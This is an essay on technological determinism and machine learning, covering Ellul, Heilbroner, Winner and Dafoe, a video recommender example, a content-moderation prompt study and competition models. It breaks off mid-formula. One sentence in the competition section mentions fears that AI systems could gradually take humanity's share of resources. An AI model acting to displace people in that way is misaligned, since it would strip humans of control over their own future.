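# Can technology dominate its makers? Technological determinism, the technological lifeworld and machine learning

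## The question and its basic terms

Philosophers, historians and sociologists of technology disagree about how far people control the things they build. Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology follows its own path, or determines how society is arranged, or both. The usual opposing view, instrumentalism, is that technology is a neutral tool whose effects depend only on how people use it. The dispute is much older than the computer, but machine learning adds a new kind of case because the engineers who train a system do not write out what it will do.

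### The neutral tool

Most people are instrumentalists without having thought about it. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, explains that for an instrumentalist, values lie outside the technology and enter only when someone decides whether and how to apply it. Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, calls the view a spontaneous product of modern civilisation and illustrates it with the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. On this view, a gun serves a bank robber and a police officer equally well, so the moral questions concern whoever is holding it.

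If that is right, technology cannot dominate anyone, though people can use tools, even ones as simple as clubs, to dominate other people. Instrumentalism combines two assumptions, at least one of which would have to be false for technology itself to dominate people. Feenberg sets them out as the axes of a chart. The first, neutrality, is that the means people use do not change their ends. The second, control, is that people could decide the next step in the development of technology according to their own intentions.

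A determinist, in Feenberg's sense, thinks that technology is neutral but outside human control. It serves universal needs such as food and shelter, and societies adapt to it as best they can. A substantivist agrees that people can't control technology but denies that it is neutral. Feenberg explains the difference by comparing money with religion. Money seems to fit any way of life because it buys almost anything, whereas a religion commits its followers to one way of life and excludes others. Substantivists think technology is like religion in this respect, because a society that adopts it for the sake of efficiency becomes devoted to efficiency. Feenberg himself thinks that technologies carry values, but that people can control technology by choosing among technologies that carry different ones.

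So technology dominates its makers only if they do not control it, and a lack of neutrality is not enough. A motorway favours drivers over pedestrians, but a city council can still vote against building it. Neutrality matters indirectly, because people who regard technology as purely technical tend to leave it to experts and so give up control they could have exercised. Swer finds this worry central to the work of the American political theorist Langdon Winner.

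### Three claims that often travel together

People can fail to control technology in several ways, and much of the literature does not distinguish between them. The path claim is that technology develops along a course that nobody chooses. The society claim is that a society's technology determines its institutions and habits. The power claim is that technology, or whoever commands it, has power over its makers that they cannot check.

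The path claim and the society claim have long been made together. Siermiński (2025), in *Young Karl Marx in the Age of Progress*, finds both in Marx's writings of the 1840s, which hold that history is the continuous development of the productive forces and that the level of those forces determines social relations. Feenberg, in *Democratic Rationalization*, separates the same two claims and calls them "unilinear progress" and "determination by the base". Within the path claim, he also distinguishes the idea that technology advances from lower to higher levels from the idea that it must pass through a single sequence of stages, which is the only deterministic one of the two.

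The path claim can hold while the society claim fails. Even if steam power had to come before electric power, whatever anyone wanted, two countries could pass through both stages and end up with different labour laws. Feenberg's evidence against the society claim is the English debate over the Factory Bill of 1844. Factory owners treated child workers as a requirement of the machinery and predicted that shorter hours for women and children would lower wages and ruin foreign trade. Regulation came anyway, and factory work grew more intense. Children became pupils and later entered the labour market with skills and discipline that new machines then depended on. The owners had mistaken an arrangement that suited them for a technical necessity. But one case cannot show that technology never constrains a society, and even here the factories had to change how they worked.

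Winner holds something like the society claim but not the path claim. In Swer's account, people choose which technical systems to build, usually without paying attention, and those systems then narrow the kinds of political life open to them, much as a law would. This view doesn't require technology to develop along a fixed course, and Winner's complaint is that people could have chosen differently.

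Feenberg accepts a version of the power claim but rejects the path and society claims. He thinks that the "masters of technical systems", among them corporate and military leaders and the professional associations of doctors and engineers, do more to shape cities, jobs and medical care than all the institutions of government together. In this version, people hold the power through technology. One can also accept the path and society claims but deny the power claim. A staircase, for example, has a fixed order of steps, and the view changes at each one, but the climber may be free to stop or go back down.

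"Determinism" has stronger and weaker senses. The political scientist Bruce Bimber reserves the word for the view that past technology and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future for society. Swer objects that hardly anyone has ever believed this, and that most writers who bear the label mean only that technology shapes, limits or helps to decide what happens. This weaker sense is the one worth arguing about. Even a false version of determinism can have effects if influential people believe it, as the factory owners' speeches suggest. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen's remark that influential people's belief that technology drives history "has real consequences".

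### Whose technology, and technology in what sense

"Makers" can mean the engineers who build a system, the firms and states that commission it, or humanity as a whole, and the claim that technology has power over its makers may be true of one group and false of another. An engineer who objects to a product often cannot stop it, but this is because engineers are employees, not because of anything special about technology. A firm can overrule its engineers, but competition may still leave it little choice. Humanity has no employer or rivals, but it also has no body that decides on its behalf. The idea that "we built it, so we can dismantle it" is plausible about humanity in the abstract, but much less so about any particular person or company.

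"Technology" is just as ambiguous. Swer distinguishes four uses of the word. Most commonly, it means artefacts, such as hammers, telephones and other devices that a user handles. It can also mean a system, a large arrangement of machines and people, such as a railway or an electricity grid. A carpenter controls a hammer directly, but it is often unclear who controls a system, and the result doesn't follow directly from any one person's will. The economist Veblen already had this sense in mind in 1904, when he described the "machine process" in *The Theory of Business Enterprise* as more comprehensive than a collection of appliances because it included the work of engineers, chemists, navigators and electricians.

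Other writers use "technology" to mean a kind of knowledge: applied science, practical skill, and the habit of looking for the greatest output from the least input. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul uses the word in this sense. Others mean an outlook, a way of picturing reality that makes technical intervention seem the natural response to it. A person can consistently hold that artefacts are harmless and that the outlook is a catastrophe. Swer suspects that much of the quarrel comes from these different meanings. Instrumentalists tend to study artefacts, while determinists tend to study systems, which helps explain why they reach different conclusions.

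The lifeworld is the everyday world that people take for granted before they have any theory about it, including the street, the working day, and what feels near or late. The word comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience as people live it. The technological lifeworld is this everyday world as formed, in large part, by tools and technical systems. Someone who switches on a kettle relies on a power grid and a water main without thinking about either. Swer uses this example to explain what the American philosopher Don Ihde calls a background relation to technology. The lifeworld matters to the question of domination because people form their preferences inside it. If a technology changes what they notice and regard as normal, it also changes the standpoint from which they would judge that technology.

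### Butler, Marx and Veblen

The fear that machines might come to rule people is at least as old as Darwinism. The English writer Samuel Butler obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he moved to New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century. In June 1863 he published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, under the name Cellarius. Butler observed that machinery had developed far faster than animals or plants, and that usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays among living things. He also observed that people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. In time, he thought, humans would stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans, and would probably live comfortably. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added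 that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. But being unable to give up machines would show only that people depend on them, not that machines rule, and Butler himself says that machines depend on people for feeding, repair and reproduction.

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848 that the industrial worker becomes an appendage of the machine. Because the machine has an owner, this claim places the power with the people who command technology. A year earlier, Marx had written that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits that remark with launching the modern debate on determinism. Chandler (1995) notes that the charge that Marx was a determinist often rests on isolated quotations of this kind, and that several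 of his defenders reject it. Marx himself described social relations shaping the machinery of the factory in the first volume of *Capital*.

The phrase "technological determinism" seems not to have come from Veblen, its reputed source, although he did believe something close to the society claim. He wrote that the discipline of machine work "acts to disintegrate the institutional heritage". USC Annenberg's *Peters reevaluates "Technological Determinism" at Annenberg Research Seminar* (2011), a report of a talk by the media scholar John Durham Peters, credits Veblen with the phrase, but Peters's later essay does not. The earliest use that Peters (2017) identifies is from 1925, by the sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes, who used it to say that he was not defending any such theory. The sociologist Robert MacIver applied it to Veblen in 1932. In *You Mean My Whole Fallacy Is Wrong*, Peters counts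 it among the pejoratives academics use to criticize one another. The label is therefore a poor guide to which of the three claims a writer accepts.

### How machine learning works

An ordinary program consists of rules that somebody wrote. A simple spam filter might delete every message that contains a listed phrase, and if it deletes the wrong message, a programmer can find the line responsible. A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers fitted to data rather than set by hand. Large systems have many billions of them.

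The makers choose the architecture, the mathematical form of the program, which specifies what goes in, what comes out, and how the parameters combine to turn one into the other. They also choose the objective, a formula that scores the outputs, and choose or collect the data. Training usually starts from random parameters. A computer runs the program on examples from the data and measures how badly the outputs score. It then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would improve the score, and shifts each one a little in the better direction. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the average error, one step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training a large system takes an enormous number of these steps.

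The makers set the conditions under which the system's behaviour arises, rather than writing that behaviour directly, and they test the system to find out how it behaves. They can still change the objective, replace the data, retrain the system or switch it off, as long as they have the authority and are willing to accept the consequences.

### A video recommender

An imaginary video platform makes its money from advertising. Its managers want viewers to stay, so the engineers train a recommender to maximise watch time. For each viewer and each video, the system estimates the chance of a click and the number of minutes the viewer will then watch, and multiplies the two. A comedy clip with a 30% chance of a click and three minutes of viewing scores 0.9 expected minutes. A long video about an alleged government cover-up, with a 10% chance of a click and 25 minutes of viewing, scores 2.5, so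 the system puts it at the top of the screen.

No engineer wrote a rule in favour of cover-ups, and perhaps none knows that the pattern exists. It was in the viewing records, and training fitted the parameters to it. The viewer's response then becomes a new record for the next round of training, while a video that the system never shows produces no record. The managers may also have wanted something other than what they measured. Someone who watches until two in the morning and regrets it counts as a success, because minutes are easier to count than regret. The engineers could push such videos down the ranking tomorrow if the firm accepted the possible loss of revenue.

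An instrumentalist would say that the firm picked a bad target, or that the viewer should have stopped watching. The five positions in the rest of the debate describe the same events differently. Those who think technology develops by its own logic would say that watch time replaced human editors' judgement because it was more efficient, and that any platform with enough data would have ended up using it. Those who stress competition would point out that a platform that did not pursue watch time would lose its viewers to one that did, whatever its managers thought of the results. Those who think people and institutions decide would say that executives chose this objective, advertisers paid for it and legislators allowed it, and that each could have done otherwise. A follower of Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who feared that modern people see everything as a resource, would notice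 that the platform treats an evening of someone's attention as a resource to be used up, and that the viewer may come to see it that way too. Those who think people and tools shape each other would say that the viewer's taste and the system's parameters are both products of the same loop, because the viewer's clicks alter the next round of training and the system's rankings alter what the viewer has the chance to like.

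## The case that technology develops by its own logic

If any video platform with enough data would have ended up maximising watch time, the wishes of one platform's managers explain very little of the outcome. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964; first published in French in 1954) offers the most ambitious account of what does explain it.

### Ellul on technique

Ellul uses the word "technique" for all the methods that people work out by reasoning and adopt because they are efficient. Machines are only one part of it. His chapters also cover economic planning, teaching, propaganda, vocational guidance, medicine and sport, so a sprinter's training schedule is technique just as a steam turbine is.

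Ellul thinks that once people have measured two methods against each other, they don't really choose between them, any more than a person chooses whether four is greater than three. He calls this the automatism of technical choice. A surgeon who knows that one operation saves more patients than another performs that operation, whatever her tastes. A manager may sign the order for the faster machine, but the order was already determined when the machines were measured.

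If that is how people choose, nobody needs to direct technical progress. Thousands of people make small improvements for local reasons, and each improvement gives somebody else a part to use or a problem to solve. Cars created a need for better roads, and then for traffic signals and car parks. Ellul calls this growth self-augmentation. He holds that it is irreversible within a given civilisation, and that it accelerates because methods combine. Ten methods make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190. Most pairs are useless, but the number worth trying can still grow faster than the number of methods. In machine learning, a new system can also help make the next improvement.

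Ellul concludes that technique is autonomous. If people make each choice on grounds of efficiency and nobody directs the combined result, then no moral or political standard governs that result. A government can ban a method, but it loses output or power by doing so, and Ellul expects the government to give way. He does not claim that machines have a will, and his argument does not depend on a ruling class. In his account, an organiser decides to produce propaganda, but mass entertainment develops in response to what tired workers want, without anyone planning it.

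The argument is weakest in its comparison with three and four, because four exceeds three only if both numbers count the same thing. A lorry is faster than a canal boat but may use more fuel per tonne, so somebody has to decide whether speed or fuel matters before measurement can show which is better, just as somebody decided to count minutes on the video platform.

Ellul answers that technique comes to supply the goals as well. He writes that people who notice they have forgotten the purpose of all their effort look for one they can establish technically. He discusses Jacques Aventur, who wanted to classify human needs by man's biological reality. Such a programme has to state needs as numbers, so it leaves out whatever can't be quantified. A small example would be a platform whose managers grew uneasy about watch time and commissioned a satisfaction survey. The survey might well be an improvement,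 but it would still give the engineers a score to maximise. Ellul also points to the scientists at Los Alamos, who lived in the desert because their experiments were dangerous, although comfort was one of the things technical progress was supposed to provide.

Ellul writes of the technical world that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". Sentences like this have given him a reputation as a doomsayer, which The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls unjust and superficial in view of his other writings and commitments. In his foreword to the American edition, he says events will go as he describes if people give up their responsibility for values and aim only to adapt. This conditional forecast is a much weaker claim than a law of history. But he offers no test for deciding whether an event such as Parliament's limiting of factory hours in the 1840s, despite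 the owners' calculations, is a counterexample or only a delay.

### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

The American economist Robert Heilbroner defended a narrower thesis that is easier to test. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), he argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because technical progress has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society must master steam before it can reach the hydroelectric plant, and live through the age of electricity before it can reach nuclear power. He limited the claim to the technology of production and to societies that want to develop it.

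He offered three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a common frontier of knowledge. Technology also seems to advance step by step. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Finally, many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead, which would be odd if inventions arrived at random.

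Heilbroner knew that this was not proof, and he also explained why a sequence should exist. Engineers cannot build what nobody understands or what nobody can manufacture. Hero of Alexandria had a working steam device in antiquity, but an economical steam engine needed large iron cylinders of tolerable accuracy. Watt and his partner Boulton struggled to make a piston fit. Making the cylinders required a metalworking industry, machine tools, specialised suppliers and capital, all of which took time to accumulate. Machine learning has a similar history. By 1986 researchers had networks with several layers and a practical way to train them, but they did not have the data and graphics processors that made large networks worthwhile until about 2012.

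These constraints make a rough order of stages very plausible, but they do much less to determine the design of any particular machine. Technology could advance without leaps along many different paths, for instance. Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner takes these clusters of alternatives as evidence that inventions have common causes. But they also show that a single need can have a couple of dozen technical answers, which fits badly with the idea of a single avenue of development.

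Prediction has a mixed record too, and Ellul preserves a good sample of it. In 1960 the French weekly *L'Express* published extracts in which eminent American and Russian scientists described the year 2000. They correctly predicted inhabited satellites and electronic stores of knowledge. They also predicted routine voyages to the moon, entirely synthetic food, an end to famine and disease, and a fourfold rise in the world's population. None of these happened, though the population roughly doubled. Heilbroner allowed for some of this when he noted that modern forecasters project likely avenues of advance rather than specific machines. But the moon forecast failed because the American government stopped paying for the Apollo rockets, even though they worked.

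### Simultaneous invention

Simultaneous invention is better evidence, because there is so much of it. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). It seems the world would still have had telephones if Bell had died young.

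Backpropagation, the calculation at the heart of modern machine learning, is a more recent case. Training requires the slope of the error with respect to every parameter. The crude way to find the slopes is to nudge one parameter at a time and run the program again, so a system with a million parameters would need about a million runs for a single training step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with one run forward and one pass back. Suppose that a network computes a series of layers, each from the one before, and write hₖ for the output of layer k and L for the final error. The chain rule of calculus gives

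∂L/∂hₖ₋₁ = (∂L/∂hₖ)(∂hₖ/∂hₖ₋₁).

The computer starts with the error and works backwards, using the slopes for each layer's output to calculate the slopes for that layer's parameters and for the output of the layer before. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the program once.

Several people found this method, or its mathematical core. Around 1960 the American control engineers Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used a backward calculation of this kind to optimise flight paths. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general method in 1970 in work on rounding errors, and Paul Werbos developed it in his 1974 Harvard thesis on prediction in the behavioural sciences. David Parker and Yann LeCun had each found it by the mid-1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version that made it standard for neural networks.

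Backpropagation had so many discoverers that it clearly did not depend on one person's genius. But they had all learned the same calculus, had digital computers, and belonged to a scientific world that shared its journals and its problems. Their rediscoveries show that a connected community could find the method, but not that such a community had to exist or had to want what the method does. A better test would compare societies with no contact. Heilbroner suggests, with some hesitation, that science developed in roughly parallel stages in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and the modern West. However, these societies were not all isolated from one another, since Arabic scholars read the Greeks and Europeans read both.

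Lists of multiple inventions also leave out inventions that were possible but never made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pictured a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, no one reaches for about 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, and two or more people reach for each of the remaining 264. Someone who studied only those 264 might conclude that every apple was bound to be picked, although more than a third stayed on the tree. With five thousand people, only about seven apples would be left. So the next invention may be close to certain in a large, well-funded field, but only as long as people keep staffing and funding it.

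Even an invention that several people make may not be widely adopted. Heilbroner himself gives the example of interchangeable parts, which manufacturers introduced first in France and then independently in England. The system caught on in neither country, for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and no guild traditions hindered it. Backpropagation, too, had little influence on neural network research for more than a decade after 1970.

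### One economic epoch

Examples like interchangeable parts led Heilbroner to limit his thesis. He pointed out that societies reward invention in some areas and not in others, and that slave labour generally discourages machinery while expensive labour encourages it. He also defended a version of the society claim, on which a given technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision, but even there he adopted William James's phrase "soft determinism". He thought the computer would certainly produce a society of technicians and bureaucrats, but that nobody could say whether capitalists or commissars would run it.

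Heilbroner's most important qualification is that technological determinism is a problem of one historical epoch, that of "high capitalism and low socialism". Markets spread new techniques almost automatically, science kept supplying more of them, and laissez-faire ideology discouraged governments from softening their effects. People therefore experienced technical change as an impersonal force, although their own institutions produced it. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

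This divides the path claim into two parts. The rough order of inventions depends on physics and on what people can manufacture, and no reform would have let people build power stations before steam engines. The feeling that a society must take each step as soon as it can depends on institutions, which people have changed before. Heilbroner's evidence for the order is much better than any evidence he gives that the compulsion is permanent.

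### Drift and sleepwalking

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) quotes Heilbroner's conclusion and suggests that "technological drift" would be a better name for it. Winner sees many lines of innovation with uncertain outcomes, whereas Ellul saw a single movement towards efficiency. People remain in charge of each device they use, but the devices interact in ways that nobody anticipated, and few institutions exist to control their combined effects.

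His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt people of northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the Sevettijärvi region for fishing trips, and the Skolts were soon using snowmobiles to herd reindeer. They could now do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals tame. The reindeer went wild, and calving fell sharply, possibly because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles and fuel cost cash, and many families sold their animals and left herding. The community had been highly egalitarian, but it divided into winners and losers, and the winners bought washing machines and telephones.

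The Skolts chose the snowmobile for a sensible reason, but they did not choose the changes that followed. Winner distinguishes a choice from an adaptive response to conditions that a choice has brought about. A family that sells its herd because it cannot afford a snowmobile has made a decision of a kind, but calling the decision free hardly explains what happened to the family. He makes the same point about an oil spill from a badly built supertanker, which follows from decades of decisions about ship design, company structure and shipping law that most of the people with oil on their beaches took no part in.

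This is a problem for ordinary democratic politics. American pluralist theorists assume that people who see a threat to their interests will organise and bargain. But if a technology's effects become visible only when they are hard to reverse, the people it harms organise too late to do more than ask for compensation. The usual remedy is to fund better forecasts and alert the groups likely to suffer. Winner doubts that more data will be enough, because he thinks the underlying ideas of choice and control are confused.

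Drift is not peculiar to machines, a difficulty Winner recognizes. Solon, Machiavelli and Hannah Arendt all observed that actions have consequences the actor cannot foresee. Modern technology adds speed and reach, and perhaps a certain inattention, which Winner calls technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. He traces it partly to the habit of thinking of technologies as tools that one can pick up and put down, and partly to the separation of the people who make things from those who use them. Technologies also rearrange everyday life in small ways, and people busy with the details seldom look at the whole. People can become more attentive, so on this account the public could have more control than it exercises.

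### When ends adapt to means

Another of Winner's ideas, reverse adaptation, comes closer to Ellul. In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have, instead of looking for means to reach a goal. For example, a space agency that has reached its destination still has rockets, factories and engineers, so its directors look for a mission that will use them. They may sincerely describe the new mission as exploration, but they chose it largely because it suited the equipment they already had.

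Content moderation, the work of deciding which posts or requests a platform should block, is a possible example in machine learning. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, describes a change in how platforms do this. Previously, policy experts wrote guidelines, human annotators applied them to thousands of examples, and engineers trained a model on the results. With a large language model, the platform can put the policy in the prompt, the written instructions the model receives. A policy team can then change the rules by editing a document, without collecting new labels or retraining the model.

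The wording of that document affects a model's decisions in ways that human readers would not expect. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, apply several versions of a policy to 2,115 user requests for playlists. Moderators at a large music platform had helped to label the requests. All the versions contained similar information, but the model was most accurate with one that used bullet points and sections and least accurate with a wordy one. A concise version and one with altered punctuation scored almost the same on average, 78.97% and 78.90%, yet the model classified some requests differently under the two.

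Palla and colleagues warn that platforms may come to write policies because they are easy for the model to apply. Suppose a platform forbids slurs except when members of the targeted group use them among themselves. A human moderator can often tell the difference, but the model makes many mistakes. The team could keep the rule and accept the errors, pay people to review the hard cases, or ban slurs entirely. A total ban would raise the model's accuracy score, because the rule would be easier to apply. After a few years the staff might believe they had always wanted a total ban, which would complete the reverse adaptation. The researchers compare the danger to the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, whose standard guidelines made local stations' programmes more alike.

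They argue for this danger but did not observe it. Their experiment measured a model's accuracy, and nobody in it rewrote a policy's aims to improve the score. One of their results complicates the worry. Accuracy rose on average, though unevenly across categories, as they added facts and examples to the policy in stages, so shorter or cruder rules did not simply score better. Newer models may also respond differently to formatting, which would change the pressure on policy writers. A convincing study would follow real policies over several years and check whether exceptions disappeared because users objected to them or because the model handled them badly.

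The paper's remedies assume that staff can still resist. The researchers propose libraries of difficult cases, such as satire and regional references, to show where a simple rule fails, and a log of each change to a prompt and the reason for it. In the invented case, the log would at least show that the platform adopted the ban to raise a score. Ellul would probably reply that these are technical solutions to a technical problem. They are, but they help people see a substitution he thought would go unnoticed.

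### Whether any of this is determinism

Bimber sorted accounts of technological determinism into three kinds. In normative accounts, such as Ellul's, a society has let efficiency and productivity displace its moral and political standards. In accounts of unintended consequences, technology has effects nobody foresaw or can control, which is close to Winner's idea of drift. Bimber reserves the word "determinism" for the third kind, nomological accounts, because only they make a strict, law-like claim.

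Normative accounts do not meet the strict definition of technological determinism because, if a society puts efficiency above everything else, its beliefs drive its choices, and beliefs can change. Effects that nobody could have predicted are also poor evidence that the future is fixed. Swer complains that hardly anyone fits the strict definition. Even Heilbroner does not, because the sequence he describes occurs only in societies that want to develop their production.

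Swer is right about the history of the word, and it would be unreasonable to deny Ellul a label that nearly everyone gives him. But Bimber's strictness reveals an ambiguity in the path claim. "A course that nobody chooses" may mean a course that nobody happened to choose, or one that nobody could have changed. The snowmobile case is good evidence that nobody chose the course, but little evidence that nobody could have changed it. Ellul needs the stronger claim, so he has to explain why a manager who turns down the more efficient method cannot keep turning it down. The usual explanation is that a competitor will ruin the manager.

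## The case that competition forces adoption

A manager who turns down a faster machine can lose her customers to a rival that buys it and cuts its prices, even if she is content with the old one. The political scientist Allan Dafoe built a theory of technological determinism on this problem in a 2015 article. He explained it again in a February 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

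Dafoe agrees with critics of determinism that a technology only gives people new options, but he thinks that military and economic competition pushes people to take them. Any group can ignore a new technology as long as its rivals do too. Once one group uses the technology to gain an advantage, the others must adopt it or gradually lose resources to that group. Dafoe calls this theory military–economic adaptationism. It doesn't need Ellul's claim that efficiency has displaced every other standard, because people may have to adopt a technology even if they hate it and know exactly what it will do to them.

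### Two rivals

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to adopt a new technology. The table gives what each receives, with A's result first.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A adopts** | 12, 4 | 7, 7 |

If B abstains, A gets 12 by adopting and 10 by abstaining. If B adopts, A gets 7 by adopting and 4 by abstaining. Adopting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both adopt and get 7 each instead of the 10 each would get if both abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither rival has made a mistake, so explaining the situation to them would not change the outcome.

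Now suppose an authority takes 2.5 from every adopter. Adopting alone then brings 9.5, less than the 10 from joint abstention, so if both are abstaining, neither rival gains by adopting. But joint adoption is also stable, because it brings each rival 4.5, while a rival that abstained alone would get 4. A's best choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to abstain. If that probability is q, abstaining brings A an expected 4 + 6q and adopting brings 4.5 + 5q, so A should abstain only if q is above one half. If the penalty were more than 3, A would do better to abstain whatever B did.

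The compulsion to adopt in this example comes from the payoffs, which a law can change. A government can fine two firms within its borders, but two great powers have no government above them. They can still threaten to retaliate against each other. Suppose they face the same choice every year and both have been abstaining. If one adopts, it gains 2 that year, then loses 3 in every later year in which the other retaliates. The threat works only if each can see the other's actions and a single year's advantage does not decide the contest permanently.

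### Growth without persuasion

Competition can also spread a technology when nobody responds to it. Suppose that a group with 10% of a region's resources adopts a technology and grows by 3% a year, while everyone else refuses it and grows by 1%. After t years the adopters' share is

0.1 × 1.03ᵗ / (0.1 × 1.03ᵗ + 0.9 × 1.01ᵗ).

That is about 44% after 100 years and 85% after 200. This could happen without any family changing its opinion of the technology from one generation to the next, but a historian who compared the region at the beginning and the end might write that its people had come to accept it.

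The refusers in this example are more than seven times as rich after 200 years as they were at the start. They have lost their share of the region's resources, but they need not lose their way of life unless the adopters outbid them for land or send an army. This is one reason Dafoe's theory needs military as well as economic competition. The calculation also holds only if the gap in growth lasts for two centuries and no children switch groups. Some AI researchers fear that humanity could lose its share to AI systems in a similar way, a prospect they call gradual disempowerment.

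### Large scales and long periods

Dafoe treats competition as one of several layers of selection and does not think it determines every design. At the lowest layer, what one person builds depends mostly on that person's ideas and tastes. Someone who wants a new kind of art to spread everywhere will eventually need money and will need other groups not to oppose it too strongly. Dafoe places economic and military competition above culture, and the natural environment above that, because a society could defeat all its neighbours and still exhaust its soil.

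Determinism should therefore fit large regions and long periods best. A sociologist who spends a year in a design office will see arguments, accidents and abandoned prototypes, while an economic historian who compares continents over five centuries will see societies with more productive technology displacing others. Dafoe observes that scholars who study technology up close usually conclude that individual decisions matter most and that scholars who take a wider view reach more deterministic conclusions, and he thinks both can be right about the scale they study.

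Dafoe draws an analogy to a science of waves in which some researchers study wind and others throw stones into the water. A colleague then reports that, all over the world, the water stands highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this finding just because their colleague can't yet explain how the Moon moves water, though they could reasonably ask for a mechanism. Dafoe offers competition as the mechanism behind the long trends in technology.

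War is rare in any one place, so most military pressure has to work through people's expectations. Dafoe compares this with aircraft design, where engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the plane to crash. Governments can similarly imagine a defeat and reform before it happens. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a minister builds railways for national greatness, one historian can credit the minister's ideology and another can attribute that ideology to competition. Dafoe accepts that this is a methodological problem.

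His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, found it hard to believe that fear of invasion explains housing policy in Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Dafoe replied that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, though an appeal to national security can still push through a domestic reform. He also gave an example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, until they became too expensive and it moved to a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament set up a board to build the grid in 1926. The First World War had already exposed the weaknesses of the old arrangement, but Parliament acted in peacetime, so the example is better evidence of pressure from costs than of a decision made under threat.

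### Japan and the gun

Dafoe chose Tokugawa Japan as a case of a society turning away from a technology that military competition favoured. The Tokugawa shoguns were military rulers who governed from 1603 until the 1860s. In his telling, the shogunate brought the country's gunsmiths together in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had lost the technology. Japan also kept most foreigners out. This lasted about two centuries.

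In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and in 1868 a new government took power in the emperor's name. It sent people abroad to study Western industry and rebuilt the army, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war. Wiblin adds that the sea had allowed Japan to fall behind, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have felt the pressure much sooner.

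Historians doubt the part of this story about guns. The usual English source is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, who argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637. Enomoto, who has written on gun control in Japan, reports that Japanese historians have heavily criticised or dismissed this argument. The military historian Peter Lorge writes that the Japanese "did not give up guns" (quoted in lupusyonderboy's blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*). Gun orders did fall, to 35 in some years and 250 in others for most of the eighteenth century. At that rate Japan would have taken decades to equip the 10,000 gunners who supposedly fought for the warlord Oda Nobunaga at Nagashino in 1575.

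The Tokugawa already had plenty of guns, had beaten their rivals at home and fought almost no foreign wars, so they had little reason to order many more guns or improve their weapons. If that is what happened, Japan is a poor example of a people renouncing a useful technology. But it still fits Dafoe's mechanism, because weapons stagnated when rivalry stopped and improved quickly when it returned. Perry's advantage came from two centuries of foreign progress in ships and artillery, and more muskets would not have removed it.

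The case is a weaker test of the theory than it seems, however. Dafoe predicts that a society under pressure will either adopt the technology or lose out to societies that have adopted it, so if Japan had refused to modernise and had then been colonised, that would have confirmed his theory too. China had faced British steamships by 1842, but its government reformed much more slowly than Japan's. Competition made refusal dangerous in both countries, but it does not explain why they responded so differently. A society that declined a decisive technology but kept its independence for centuries beside armed rivals who had it would be better evidence against Dafoe.

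### Two centuries of adoption

Milner and Solstad offer a larger body of evidence in *Technological Change and the International System*. They asked whether countries adopt technology faster when power is more evenly spread among them. They reason that established firms usually press governments to block new technology. When states are evenly matched, disputes are more likely and a backward country has more to fear, so its government has more reason to overrule the firms.

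They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year they measured the growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the leading country, so that a nation that sent fewer telegrams after buying telephones would not look backward. They measured the concentration of power with a standard index,

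√[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)],

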